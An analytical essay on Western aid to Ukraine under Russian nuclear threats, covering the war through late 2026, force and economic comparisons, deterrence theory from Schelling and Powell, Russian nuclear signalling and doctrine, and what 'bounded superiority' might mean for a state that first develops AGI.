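# Western support for Ukraine under Russian nuclear threats, and what it implies for an AGI leader

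## The war, the two sides' resources and the nuclear terms

Russia began a full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, eight years after it seized Crimea and part of the Donbas, the industrial region in Ukraine's east. Ukraine does not belong to NATO, an alliance of 32 North American and European states that promise to defend one another, and no NATO government has sent its army into the fighting. NATO members and their partners have instead given Ukraine money, weapons, training and intelligence, and have put sanctions on Russia. Throughout the war, Russian officials have reminded them that Russia has nuclear weapons.

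NATO's economies together are about 25 times the size of Russia's, yet after nearly five years the war still has no winner. Western governments sent some weapons late, limited the use of others and kept their own troops out. Analysts disagree about how much of this restraint came from fear of nuclear war rather than thin stocks, energy prices and domestic politics. The war also raises the question of how much of a large advantage a state can use against another state that is able to destroy it. Bounded superiority is an advantage in wealth, technology or arms that its holder cannot fully use because of the risk of nuclear escalation. A state could face this limit if it were the first to have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Its economic lead might grow larger than NATO's over Russia, but some of its rivals would still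 have nuclear missiles.

### The war from 2022 to December 2026

Russia planned to seize Kyiv within days and all of Ukraine within weeks or months, according to *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review* (Chyba, 2025). Ukrainian resistance, backed by Western intelligence and weapons, defeated that plan, and Russian troops left the area around Kyiv after about six weeks. In autumn 2022 Ukraine drove them out of most of the Kharkiv region in the north-east and back across the Dnipro river at Kherson in the south. Its next big offensive, in summer 2023, failed to break through. From then on Russia mostly held the initiative but suffered heavy losses. Chyba cites estimates of up to a million Russian casualties by mid-2025, including as many as 250,000 dead.

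The front has moved very little in the past two years, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine ready for ceasefire along current front line, Zelensky says*. Arab News' *Russian gains in Ukraine restricted in November* reports the news agency AFP's calculation that Russia took hundreds of square kilometres a month in 2024 and 2025. AFP works from maps by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank. Ukraine covers about 600,000 square kilometres, so that pace was roughly one percent of the country a year. Since May 2026 the average has dropped to about 10.5 square kilometres a month. Russia holds about 19 percent of Ukraine, and much of that is Crimea and the parts of the Donbas that it or its proxies controlled before the invasion.

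In 2026 Ukraine began to take some ground back. In late May it launched Operation Vivaldi against a Russian salient north of the town of Lyman, in Donetsk region. Cole (2026) reports in *Map shows how Ukraine war shifted* that the operation stopped Russia from encircling the "Fortress Belt", a chain of heavily defended cities. Andrii Biletskyi, a Ukrainian corps commander, claimed in October that it had freed 16 settlements and 277 square kilometres. Russia lost slightly more land than it took in both September and October, and on 1 November ISW judged that Russian forces had lost the initiative across the theatre (*Russian forces lose initiative across most front sectors amid record October losses*, The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026). In November Russia made a net gain of just under 20 square kilometres. Ukraine has not achieved a breakthrough. Giorgi Revishvili, an analyst whom Cole interviewed,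 attributes the change largely to Ukrainian strikes on depots, headquarters and supply hubs behind the Russian line.

Russia has put more of its effort into bombardment. During 2026 it repeatedly struck ports, factories and warehouses, and as winter approached it began targeting the power supply of Kyiv and Odesa. Bern (2026), in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 3, 2026*, ISW's daily report, described an intensifying campaign against Kyiv and other cities, with daytime strikes on three consecutive days.

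Diplomacy, like the front, has moved slowly. American mediators brought Russian and Ukrainian negotiators together in January and February 2026, but the talks stopped when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. They resumed in Abu Dhabi on 10–11 November. The delegations agreed in principle on a large prisoner exchange, as Rouhana (2026) reported in *Russia, Ukraine reach deal on prisoner swap*, but on little else. Vladimir Putin, the Russian president, still demands that Ukraine withdraw from the part of the Donbas it holds and from two other regions that Russia only partly occupies, according to The Irish Times' *US envoys to meet Putin and Zelenskiy after peace talks end* (2026). His army has been unable to take that land.

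The Russian agenda also extends well beyond Ukraine. Meduza's *Russia–Ukraine peace talks conclude in Abu Dhabi with prisoner exchange agreement* (2026) reports that Vladimir Medinsky, who led the Russian delegation, named the European security system as the central topic of the talks. European governments fear a settlement that would in effect close NATO to new members and require it to withdraw troops and equipment from its eastern states. The NATO countries are therefore arguing over their own position as well as Ukraine's, which gives them more than a small stake in the war.

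On 29 November the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, offered a ceasefire along the present front line and called it "a very big compromise". Antena 3's *Zelenski spune că Ucraina este pregătită pentru o încetare a focului* reported that he ruled out formally recognising Russia's annexations, and that the Kremlin said another round of talks in Abu Dhabi was planned but had no date. The prisoner exchange was also stalled at the start of December. Medinsky claimed that Ukraine had accepted only 117 of the 1,175 names on his list, according to UNN's *The Russian side accused Ukraine of delaying a large-scale exchange of prisoners* (2026). The Ukrainian office in charge of prisoners denied on 2 December that it was delaying the exchange.

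### What each side has

The figures below come from four organisations. The World Bank publishes national output and population, and the NATO totals add up the member states' figures. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates military spending. The Kiel Institute, a German economic research centre, runs the Ukraine Support Tracker, which adds up what governments have allocated to Ukraine. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) estimates nuclear arsenals. Its 2025 count, 12,331 warheads worldwide, is the one in Chyba's article.

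| | NATO members | Ukraine | Russia | Year and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP at market exchange rates | about $55 trillion | about $0.19 trillion | about $2.2 trillion | 2024, World Bank |
| Military spending | $1,506 billion | $65 billion | $149 billion (estimate) | 2024, SIPRI |
| Population | about 980 million | about 38 million | about 144 million | 2024, World Bank |
| Aid to Ukraine | United States €114 billion; European states €132 billion | €267 billion from all donors | none | January 2022 to December 2024, Kiel Institute |
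| Nuclear warheads, retired ones included | 5,792 (United States 5,277, France 290, United Kingdom 225) | 0 | 5,449 | 2025, FAS |

NATO leads Russia by about 25 to 1 in economic output, 10 to 1 in military spending and 7 to 1 in population, but the two sides have roughly equal numbers of nuclear warheads. Russia is well ahead in the short-range weapons that an army might use on a battlefield. Chyba compares more than a thousand Russian tactical weapons with perhaps 200 NATO gravity bombs, some hundreds of air-launched cruise missiles and a small number of low-yield submarine warheads. These counts may not matter much, since a small fraction of either arsenal would be enough to ruin the other side.

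GDP is a poor guide to what a country can put on a battlefield. It counts everything an economy sells, including rents and insurance, and converting it at market exchange rates makes Russia's economy look smaller still. Russia pays its soldiers and arms workers in roubles at Russian prices, so a dollar's worth of roubles buys more shells and recruits there than a dollar does in the United States. Adjusted for purchasing power, the Russian economy is worth roughly $7 trillion, and NATO's lead falls to about 10 to 1. In early 2025 the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, made the same adjustment to military budgets and put Russia's 2024 spending at $462 billion, slightly more than all of Europe's. That comparison favours Russia because the European total was left at market rates, but the adjusted figure is still a better guide to the ground war than the $149 billion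 in the table.

Factory capacity is a separate problem from money. In March 2024 CNN reported NATO intelligence estimates that Russia was making about three million artillery rounds a year, while the United States and Europe together could make about 1.2 million a year for Ukraine. Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, said in 2025 that Russia produced as much ammunition in three months as the whole alliance did in a year. He was arguing for bigger defence budgets, so the ratio deserves some caution, but nobody seriously disputes that Russia was producing more. Western governments had let their shell plants shrink after the Cold War, and even a rich country has to wait for new explosives lines to be built.

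Ukraine's General Staff counted 68,104 Russian soldiers killed or badly wounded in November 2026, the highest monthly figure of the war, up from the previous record of 54,000 in October. *Скільки території окупувала Росія у листопаді 2026 року* (2026), a news report by the Ukrainian outlet Факти ICTV, cites ISW's calculation that this was about 3,424 casualties for each of the 19.89 square kilometres Russia gained on net. The count comes from Russia's enemy and may well be too high, but even half of it would exceed any NATO army's losses in a single month since the Second World War. A government that can keep accepting such losses can fight a larger war with a small economy than its budget would suggest.

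The main reason to discount NATO's $1,506 billion is that most of it pays for ships, aircraft and divisions that its governments chose not to send to fight in Ukraine. Ukraine received aid instead, which by the Kiel total is around €90 billion a year, less than a quarter of one percent of NATO's combined GDP. Shell shortages, rather than nuclear threats, explain some of the gap between what the West had and what it used, but they cannot explain why NATO kept its divisions out of the war.

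### Deterrence, second strikes, shadows and red lines

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to do something it has not yet done. Chyba distinguishes two kinds. Deterrence by denial convinces the opponent that the action will fail, or will achieve too little to justify the losses. Deterrence by punishment convinces it that the resulting harm will outweigh the gain. In the winter of 2021–22 Western governments tried to deter the invasion, largely by warning Russia of the consequences. They failed partly because several of them had misjudged how much harm Putin would accept; French intelligence reportedly thought the consequences for Moscow too "monstrous" for him to go ahead. Once the war had begun, Russia used nuclear threats to deter NATO from sending in its armies. They have stayed out, though it is hard to establish whether the threats are the reason.

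Coercion means making an opponent do something, or stop something already under way. Some writers also use the word for deterrence. Thomas Schelling, the American economist who shaped much of this theory, called the narrower meaning "compellence". Coercion is usually harder than deterrence, because a government that yields to it has to back down in public, while a deterred government can claim that it never meant to act. Russia has tried to coerce Ukraine with invasion, bombardment and hints of nuclear use, and Ukraine has gone on fighting. Russian threats about Western weapons are attempts at deterrence when they are meant to prevent the first delivery of a type of missile, and attempts at coercion when they are meant to halt deliveries that have already begun.

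A secure second strike is the ability to retaliate with devastating nuclear force after absorbing a nuclear attack. Russia has it because it spreads its long-range weapons over silos, road-mobile launchers, submarines and bombers, and no attacker could count on destroying them all at once. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed or damaged a number of Russia's strategic bombers on their airfields. The loss was painful, but Russia's power to retaliate stayed much the same because the missiles in silos, on trucks and at sea were untouched. Missile defences have not removed that power so far, and Chyba sees no credible protection against a large missile attack, despite Washington's hopes for its planned "Golden Dome" shield. NATO therefore has no way to remove the Russian arsenal despite its wealth, and every Western decision about Ukraine has to start from that fact.

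The nuclear shadow is the influence that the possibility of nuclear use has on decisions in a conflict where no nuclear weapon is fired. It does not depend on an explicit threat. Its clearest effect in this war was on how Washington increased its help to Ukraine. According to Chyba, who takes the point from the political scientist Janice Gross Stein, the Biden administration gave Ukraine a somewhat stronger weapon or somewhat loosened the rules for using one, watched how Moscow reacted, and went a step further if Moscow responded only with words. If Russia had no nuclear weapons, Washington would have had much less reason to move so gradually.

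A red line is an action that a state says, or lets others believe, will bring a severe response. Putin drew one in September 2024, when he said that Western permission for long-range strikes into Russia would put NATO countries at war with it. The West has red lines too. President Joe Biden said repeatedly that the United States would defend every inch of NATO territory. Russia has not attacked the depots and railways in NATO countries that carry weapons to Ukraine, though they would be valuable targets. It has limited itself to incursions into NATO airspace and other harassment. Chyba cannot tell whether this is because of NATO's nuclear weapons or simply the prospect of war with a far stronger alliance, and he suspects that the Russians may not know either.

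## Why a stronger state may hold back against a nuclear one

Russia and the United States both have a secure second strike, so a Russian nuclear attack on a NATO country would put Russia's own survival at risk. That makes a Russian threat to launch one over Ukraine hard to believe, and an American threat to strike Russia has the same weakness. The two arsenals still influence the war, so its outcome does not depend only on which side has more money and better conventional arms. Deterrence theorists have explained since the 1950s that this is because leaders can lose control of a war, and one side may be willing to run more of that risk than the other.

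### The stability–instability paradox

The American political scientist Glenn Snyder gave the classic statement of the paradox in a 1965 essay, "The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror". He argued that when neither side can disarm the other by striking first, and both know it, they will be "less inhibited about initiating conventional war" (quoted in *Threading the Needle*, a 2025 article on conventional coercion between nuclear powers). If one side had a chance of disarming the other, a border clash might tempt it to strike early, or frighten its opponent into firing before it lost its missiles, so both would have good reason to avoid clashes. Once both arsenals can survive an attack, that danger shrinks and a limited war looks safer to start.

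Robert Jervis of Columbia University argued more generally in *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984) that the more stable the balance is at the level of all-out nuclear war, the less stable it becomes at lower levels of violence. But in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) he argued that no government can be sure a conventional war will stay conventional, and that this uncertainty restrains smaller wars too. Secure arsenals can therefore make a limited war look like an acceptable risk, while the chance of losing control makes it frightening. Only evidence can show which effect is stronger.

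The evidence is thin. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Kroenig and Trager, 2015) found that several measures of nuclear stability were associated with a substantially higher probability of conventional conflict. But few states have nuclear weapons and they seldom fight one another, so a few pairs, such as India and Pakistan, probably have a large influence on any such result. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023), a review of books that attack Jervis's theory, retains the theory's prediction that war between nuclear powers will remain unlikely where leaders still fear inadvertent escalation.

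The paradox applies to both sides in Ukraine. Russia could invade a neighbour and expect that no NATO army would drive it out, because that would mean war with a nuclear power. Chyba quotes the political scientist Mark Bell, who calls Russia's nuclear weapons "a shield behind which Russia can engage in aggression". NATO's nuclear weapons also protect its members while they arm Ukraine. In the Cold War, the Soviet Union likewise armed North Vietnam against American troops, and the United States armed the Afghan resistance against Soviet ones. According to Stein's *Escalation Management in Ukraine* (2023), mutual vulnerability made direct war between the superpowers less likely and proxy wars safer, provided that neither escalated. The paradox can explain both the invasion and the arms supply, but it doesn't predict how far either side will go.

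### The threat that leaves something to chance

Thomas Schelling got around the credibility problem with a threat that doesn't depend on a deliberate decision to strike. In a threat that leaves something to chance, a government takes a step that makes disaster somewhat more likely for both sides, and its opponent has to decide whether to carry on. In a 1959 memo for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Schelling summed up the message as "I may or I may not, and even I can't be altogether sure."

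Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) describes a hitchhiker who pulls a gun on a driver. The driver threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. Nobody would believe that he would crash on purpose, but he can press the accelerator, and at high speed a crash might happen anyway. If the car were safe below sixty and certain to crash at sixty, the threat would be useless, because the hitchhiker would know that the driver would never reach sixty.

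Schelling also worked out how large the chance of disaster must be for a threat to deter. Suppose the opponent gains 1 by defying the threat, gains nothing by complying, and loses X if the disaster happens. If the chance of disaster is q, defiance is worth (1 − q) − qX on average, which is below zero when q is greater than 1/(1 + X). So if the disaster is a hundred times as bad as the prize is good, a chance of about 1 percent is enough. Schelling advised keeping q close to this minimum. A threat does the threatener little harm if the opponent gives way, but it may fail because of a garbled message or a misjudged opponent, and then the threatener shares the risk of disaster.

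In a real war, nuclear escalation could happen by chance in several ways. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, lists false alarms in warning systems, misread maps, soldiers who exceed their orders, and attacks on communications that the enemy also needs for its nuclear forces. Pauly and McDermott, in a 2022–23 article on the psychology of brinkmanship, add that leaders differ in their tolerance for risk and control over their emotions. Chyba interprets Russia's transfer of tactical nuclear weapons to Belarus as the kind of move Schelling described, because it added little to Russia's capabilities but created another opportunity for a mistake.

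Stein points out that such threats suit the side that fears it is losing. During the Cold War, NATO faced larger Soviet armies in Europe, and the United States refused to rule out using nuclear weapons first. Russia now has the weaker conventional forces and has adopted what Stein calls only a weak approximation of the same method.

### The balance of resolve

How much risk a government will accept depends on what it stands to gain or lose. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, defined a state's resolve as the greatest risk of a nuclear strike that it would run in order to prevail. Robert Powell was a game theorist at Berkeley, and he turned the definition into a formula. Let w be the value of winning, s the cost of backing down and d the cost of a nuclear disaster. Running a risk r is worth w(1 − r) − dr on average, while backing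 down is worth −s. The state should carry on as long as running the risk is worth at least as much as backing down, so its resolve is

R = (w + s)/(w + d).

If a government values winning at 100, backing down at −50 and disaster at −10,000, its resolve, meaning the highest risk of disaster it would accept, is about 1.5 percent. If it valued backing down at −500, perhaps because its rule depends on the war, its resolve would be about 6 percent. The formula doesn't include GDP or army size, so a poorer state can have more resolve than a richer one if it cares more about the outcome.

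The balance of resolve is a comparison of the risks that the two sides are willing to run. Powell compares brinkmanship to an auction in which the bidders offer risk instead of money, and even the loser bears the risk it bid. If both sides know which of them will run more risk, there is no crisis, because the less resolute state expects to be outbid and gives way before the contest starts. Crises arise when each side thinks it may be the more resolute. Even then states are cautious. In one of Powell's numerical cases, a state that would accept a 10 percent risk to be sure of winning ends up running a risk of about 1.5 percent.

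Stein judges that Russia feels it has far more directly at stake in Ukraine than the United States and NATO do. If Western governments agree, Powell's argument gives them a reason to hold back there despite their wealth. Russia has a similar reason to hold back over Estonia, which NATO has promised to defend. The balance may also vary within Ukraine, since Russia probably cares more about keeping Crimea than about a village near Kharkiv. But neither side knows how much risk the other will accept, and Putin gains by appearing willing to accept a lot.

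Some research casts doubt on the emphasis on stakes. A Stanton Foundation memo describes a study of 54 nuclear crises in which states with nuclear superiority were more likely to win, while differences in stakes did not explain the outcomes. The finding may say little about Ukraine, because Russia and the United States have arsenals of about the same size. It is also hard to measure, years later, how much a government cared about the outcome. In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book on nuclear coercion, Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are poor tools for making another state give way, partly because they are of little use for conquest. That fits Ukraine's refusal to surrender but applies less to NATO, since Russia mainly wants to keep NATO's armies out of the war.

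### Powell's model of force and risk

Standard accounts of brinkmanship almost entirely leave out conventional military strength. Powell saw this as a flaw, because leaders in some real crises have had to choose between using more military power and keeping the nuclear risk down. His *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) includes that choice in a model of brinkmanship.

In the model, a challenger decides how much force to use against a defender. More force improves its chance of winning if the war stays conventional, but also raises the risk of a nuclear exchange. The defender can then raise the nuclear risk further without changing the odds on the battlefield. Schram notes that the model simplifies by letting only one side choose its level of force and by assuming that more force always adds nuclear risk. The challenger need not be the aggressor. Russia was the challenger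 in February 2022, when it decided how much force to use against a country that NATO might help, but NATO is the challenger when it considers sending Ukraine something that could drive Russia back.

*Nuclear Brinkmanship and Military Power* (Saltzman Institute, 2012), the abstract of a lecture that Powell gave on the model, describes how the results depend on what the two sides know. If both know that the challenger is more resolute, it adds force until the improvement in its odds no longer outweighs the added risk of catastrophe. If both know that the defender is more resolute, the challenger limits its force to keep the crisis stable, because too much would let the defender push the risk past what the challenger will accept. If neither knows who is more resolute, the challenger may use a great deal of force and both may run a high risk of disaster.

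In the 2015 article, Powell showed that a challenger uses less force the more likely the defender is to have more resolve. He also showed that when each addition of force becomes more dangerous, large-scale fighting becomes less likely and low-level fighting more likely. In Snyder's version, by contrast, a less stable nuclear balance discourages conventional war in general. Schram thinks Powell's model can explain the 1999 Kargil War. Pakistani troops seized heights on India's side of the line that divides Kashmir, and India fought to retake them but kept its ground forces from crossing the line.

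Governments can also limit how they use force. *Threading the Needle* lists limits on location, targets, the number of forces and the length of the operation. If Ukraine's partners only support fighting inside Ukraine and leave Russia's missile bases alone, Moscow has less reason to think that they want to destroy the Russian state. A limited operation can still succeed, but the limits make victory harder, and *Threading the Needle* predicts that successes will be rare.

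### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the trade-off. The calculation is much simpler than Powell's model, because the opponent does nothing in it. A state chooses what share of its strength to use, m, from 0 to 1. It is fighting for a prize worth 100, and its chance of getting it is 0.2 + 0.4m. A nuclear war would cost it 10,000, and the chance of one is 0.01m². On average the state can expect

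100(0.2 + 0.4m) − 10,000(0.01m²) = 20 + 40m − 100m².

| Share of strength used (m) | Chance of the prize | Chance of nuclear war | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 28% | 0.04% | 24 |
| 0.4 | 36% | 0.16% | 20 |
| 0.6 | 44% | 0.36% | 8 |
| 1 | 60% | 1% | −40 |

The best choice is m = 0.2, where the marginal benefit of force (40) equals the marginal expected loss from nuclear war (200m), so the state uses only a fifth of its strength. Using all of it would more than double the chance of winning the prize, but it would also create a 1 percent chance of nuclear war, an expected loss of 100, which is as much as the whole prize is worth.

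Now suppose a new technology, such as AGI, makes the state's strength twice as effective, so that its chance of winning the prize is 0.2 + 0.8m. The best share of its strength to use rises to 0.4, and its chance of winning rises to 52 percent. The state is better off, but it still leaves 60 percent of its strength unused, and it runs four times the nuclear risk it ran before.

A change in the believed risk has a larger effect. If the state comes to think that the chance of nuclear war is only 0.001m², a tenth of the earlier figure, the net value becomes 20 + 40m − 10m². This rises until m = 1, so the state should use everything it has. A fivefold fall in the believed risk would be enough to produce the same result. Russia can do little about NATO's wealth, but it can try to change what NATO governments believe about the risk. This is one purpose of nuclear signalling, which uses words, doctrine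 changes, exercises and deployments to remind others that nuclear use is possible.

The state may overestimate or underestimate the risk. If the true risk is 0.001m² but the state believes it is 0.01m², it uses a fifth of its strength and gets 27.6, when it could have had 50. Some critics of Western policy think this kind of self-deterrence, holding back out of unwarranted fear, happened in Ukraine. If the true risk is 0.01m² but the state believes it is 0.001m², it uses all its strength and gets −40, when it could have had 24. With these numbers, underestimating the risk loses the state almost three times as much as overestimating it, which is an argument for caution when nobody knows the true figure. But the example leaves out the harm that restraint does to Ukraine, and the chance that giving way to one nuclear threat encourages another. Counting either would make more force worthwhile.

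The result also depends on how the risk grows. If it grew linearly, at 0.01m, each unit of strength would add 40 to the expected gains and 100 to the expected losses, so the state should use no force. The state chooses a modest amount of force only because the first units add almost no risk and later ones add much more.

In Schram's model, using more force can lower the risk of nuclear war by shortening the fighting. A longer war gives accidents more opportunity to happen, and evenly matched armies fight the longest. He puts the chance that a war ends in a nuclear exchange at n/(n + α/(p(1 − p))), where p is the defender's chance of winning a conventional war, n is the rate at which accidents could turn the war nuclear, and α sets how quickly wars end by ordinary means. If n = 0.01 and α = 0.25, for example, an evenly matched war has about a 1 percent chance of turning nuclear, but the chance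 falls to about 0.36 percent if one side is 90 percent likely to win. Schram uses this argument to explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian revolution of 1956 so quickly.

On this view, arming Ukraine just enough to keep it from losing might be the more dangerous policy, because it prolongs the war. But Schram's model covers two nuclear states fighting over something that neither considers vital. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and Putin may consider the outcome vital. Stein reports that American officials thought Putin might use unconventional weapons if his army faced sudden defeat or collapse, which a quick Ukrainian victory could bring about.

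### What to look for in Ukraine

If the theory is right, Western limits on aid should depend more on the danger of escalation than on cost. Governments should have withheld help that could bring their own forces into contact with Russia's, or that threatened Russia's nuclear forces, even when they had plenty to give. They should have become more cautious when their fear rose, as it did in autumn 2022, and sent more after Russia did not retaliate for an earlier step. Records from before each decision should show officials weighing the risk of nuclear war. Later accounts are weaker evidence, because officials can cite that risk to excuse a choice they made for other reasons. Russia should also show restraint, above all towards NATO territory.

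Other findings would count against the theory. If governments held back mainly scarce weapons and sent them once factories caught up, limited stocks would be the better explanation. If the limits stayed the same while estimates of the nuclear risk rose and fell, those estimates can hardly have driven policy. Large differences between governments that face the same Russian missiles would suggest that domestic politics mattered, although some leaders may tolerate more risk than others. The theory would also be weaker if the same governments were just as reluctant to help a country fight a non-nuclear invader.

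The theory is hard to refute because nobody can observe the risk. No one has used a nuclear weapon since 2022, but that outcome is almost as likely if the risk was 5 percent as if it was 0.1 percent. A defender of the theory can also explain nearly any decision after the fact by assuming that leaders believed in whatever level of danger fits it. The most informative cases are weapons that a government had in stock all along, refused to send at first and later sent. Such a case supports the theory if the main change in the meantime was the government's estimate of how Russia would react, but the support is weaker if an election, a budget vote or a new production line came in between.

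## What Russia threatened, and the scare of autumn 2022

Putin made the first nuclear threat of the war in the speech that announced it on 24 February 2022, warning that anyone who stood in Russia's way would face consequences "such as you have never seen in your entire history". He did not mention nuclear weapons, but few listeners doubted what he meant. *The Long Shadow*, a 2024 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), treats the speech as the first of many implicit threats meant to keep NATO out of the fighting. Russia has since added alert orders, drills, missile tests, a deployment to Belarus and a new doctrine. Verbal threats are easy to make, and Russia has often taken them back within days. Steps that involve forces or formal documents are harder to reverse, so they deserve more attention.

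### Speeches, alerts and exercises

On 27 February 2022 Putin ordered Russia's deterrence forces onto "high combat alert", citing Western sanctions and aggressive statements by NATO officials. The Russian phrase matched no alert level that Western specialists knew. The next day Sergei Shoigu, then defence minister, reported that he had put more staff in the command posts of the strategic nuclear forces. American officials told reporters that they saw no "muscle movements" in those forces. Some experts guessed that Russia had readied its command network (Williams, Hartigan and colleagues, *Deter and Divide*, CSIS, 2023), but nobody confirmed it.

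Washington tried to reduce tensions. On 2 March the Pentagon postponed a routine test of a Minuteman III, the American land-based intercontinental missile, and a month later the Air Force cancelled it. Russia still tested its new Sarmat intercontinental missile on 20 April, and Putin announced the test himself. The United States resumed testing in June.

Russian officials meanwhile alternated between threats and reassurance. On 28 March Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin spokesman, said that Russia would use nuclear weapons only if the existence of the state were at stake, then reminded listeners of Putin's warning on the first day of the war. According to a timeline of headlines kept by UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, foreign minister Sergei Lavrov warned on 25 April against underestimating the threat of nuclear war. On 6 May his ministry ruled out nuclear use in Ukraine, and on 10 May the official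 answer was that everything was in the military doctrine.

Horovitz and Smetana, in *Documentation Nuclear Escalation Dynamics*, an online chronology by researchers in Berlin and Prague, distinguish between these kinds of statement. Quoting the published doctrine adds nothing new, while setting a new condition, as Putin did on 24 February, is a coercive threat. Many other statements warn only that events could get out of control, without threatening a strike. In September 2022, for example, the deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said that American involvement risked a direct armed clash between the two largest nuclear powers. This kind of warning is close to what Schelling called "the threat that leaves something to chance."

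Russia backs up its verbal threats with military exercises. It held a large nuclear drill outside its usual calendar just before the invasion, and another in late October 2022, at the worst moment of the scare described below. In May 2024 it announced drills for its tactical nuclear forces and blamed provocative statements by Western officials. In autumn 2025 it combined its strategic exercise with announced tests of the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and the Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. Nuclear states and NATO hold such drills every year, and most of Russia's would have taken place without a war, but Russia controls their timing and publicity.

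### Belarus

Belarus gave up its non-nuclear status in a referendum on 27 February 2022, the day of the alert order. In June Putin promised its president, Aleksandr Lukashenko, missiles and aircraft that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. On 25 March 2023 Putin announced that Russia would station tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus and keep control of them. He compared this to the nuclear bombs that the United States stores in several European NATO countries. The comparison was awkward for NATO, which had to defend its own arrangement while criticising Russia's, and for Russia, which had objected to NATO's nuclear sharing for decades.

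Nobody outside the Russian and Belarusian governments has shown publicly that the warheads are in Belarus. Putin said in June 2023 that the first had arrived. *Nuclear risk during the Russo-Ukrainian war (2022–present)*, an online reference article, lists Iskander short-range missiles and bombs for Su-25 aircraft as the planned weapons and says the deployment may have been completed in late 2024. CNA, an American research organisation that studied satellite images of the Belarusian sites, wrote in October 2025 only that Russia had "reportedly" deployed them. *Russian Nuclear Weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), the FAS team's yearly count of the Russian arsenal, reported in May 2026 that a nuclear storage site in Belarus appeared to be nearing completion. Either Russia keeps any warheads in Belarus somewhere less permanent, or the deployment has been slower than Putin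 claimed.

Analysts also disagree about how much the weapons in Belarus matter militarily. CNA argues that they could hit eastern NATO states with very little warning and would make Western intervention in Belarus more dangerous. But Russia already had Iskander missiles in Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, so the added reach is modest. That fits Chyba's view that Russia mainly created another chance for a mistake. Hans Kristensen of FAS told The Cipher Brief that such steps are partly a game to convince the West that Russia is serious.

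### The doctrine of November 2024 and the Oreshnik

Russia published its nuclear doctrine for the first time in June 2020. Putin previewed a revision before his Security Council on 25 September 2024. Liang and Mutalov (2024, *Putin Previews Changes To Nuclear Policy*) report that the revision came out of a yearlong review by several ministries. He signed the new version on 19 November, two days after news broke that President Biden had let Ukraine fire American ATACMS missiles into Russia. Biden's decision may explain the date of the signature, but it can hardly explain the content, since nearly all of it was public in September.

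The table compares Russia's conditions for nuclear use in 2020 and 2024. The 2020 conditions follow the CSIS summary of that year's document, and the 2024 conditions come from the Foreign Ministry's official English text of *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024).

| Event | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile launch | Reliable data on a launch against Russia or its allies | The same |
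| Attack with nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction | On Russia or its allies | Also on Russian troops and facilities abroad |
| Interference with the nuclear forces | Attacks on the systems that command them | Actions against critical state or military infrastructure that would disrupt a nuclear response |
| Conventional attack | Aggression that threatens "the very existence" of the state | Aggression that creates a "critical threat" to the sovereignty "and (or)" territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus |
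| Air attack | No separate condition | Reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones that cross the border |

The largest change is to the condition for using nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack, which the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine* also singles out. Few conventional attacks could end the Russian state, but many could threaten its territory. In September Putin had spoken only of a critical threat to sovereignty. The final text added a threat to territorial integrity as an alternative, so losing land could be enough. Another clause treats an attack by a non-nuclear state with the support of a nuclear one as a joint attack by both, which describes Ukraine and its American, British and French suppliers. The 2020 document, as translated by CNA (2020), called nuclear weapons "exclusively" a means of deterrence, and the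 new one drops that word.

Read literally, the new conditions were already met on the day Putin signed them. Ukrainian troops held part of Russia's Kursk region, and Ukraine was sending large numbers of drones across the border. Russia also claims four Ukrainian regions as its own territory, and Ukraine still held parts of them. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, and the text did not oblige it to, since Russia only "reserves the right" to respond and leaves the decision to its president. The document does not define "critical" or "massive", and it lists uncertainty about the scale, time and place of nuclear use among the principles of Russian deterrence. The revision therefore gave Putin more situations in which he could claim a legal basis for a nuclear strike.

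On 21 November 2024, two days after the signature, Russia fired a new ballistic missile called the Oreshnik at the Pivdenmash aerospace factory in Dnipro. It was the first combat use of a missile type that normally carries several nuclear warheads, each with its own target, though this one had no nuclear payload. Putin presented the launch as an answer to Ukrainian strikes on Russia with American and British missiles. While the missile was in flight, nobody on the ground could have known what it was carrying, and that was presumably much of its effect. But Russia had notified Washington shortly before through the channel the two countries keep for avoiding nuclear accidents. Russia wanted to frighten Western governments without any risk that they would mistake the launch for a nuclear attack.

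### The threats of 2026

In February 2026 Russia's foreign intelligence service accused Britain and France of planning to give Ukraine a nuclear warhead, or the technology to build one. Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council and a former president, threatened to use tactical nuclear weapons against Ukraine and its suppliers if that happened. Ukraine, Britain and France denied the accusation, and according to Adevărul's *Rusia readuce amenințarea nucleară în prim-plan*, the British and French governments sent a joint letter of denial to the UN secretary general. Russia offered no public proof. It had made a similar claim in October 2022, that Ukraine was building a radioactive bomb.

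In late August Bloomberg reported, citing sources close to the Kremlin, that more Russian officials thought Putin might at some point consider a tactical nuclear strike. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Russian officials believe Putin could launch nuclear strike on Ukraine, media reports*, the sources described such a strike as a last resort, and there was no sign of preparation. Officials who talk to foreign reporters about nuclear use may believe what they say, but they are also spreading a message that suits the Kremlin.

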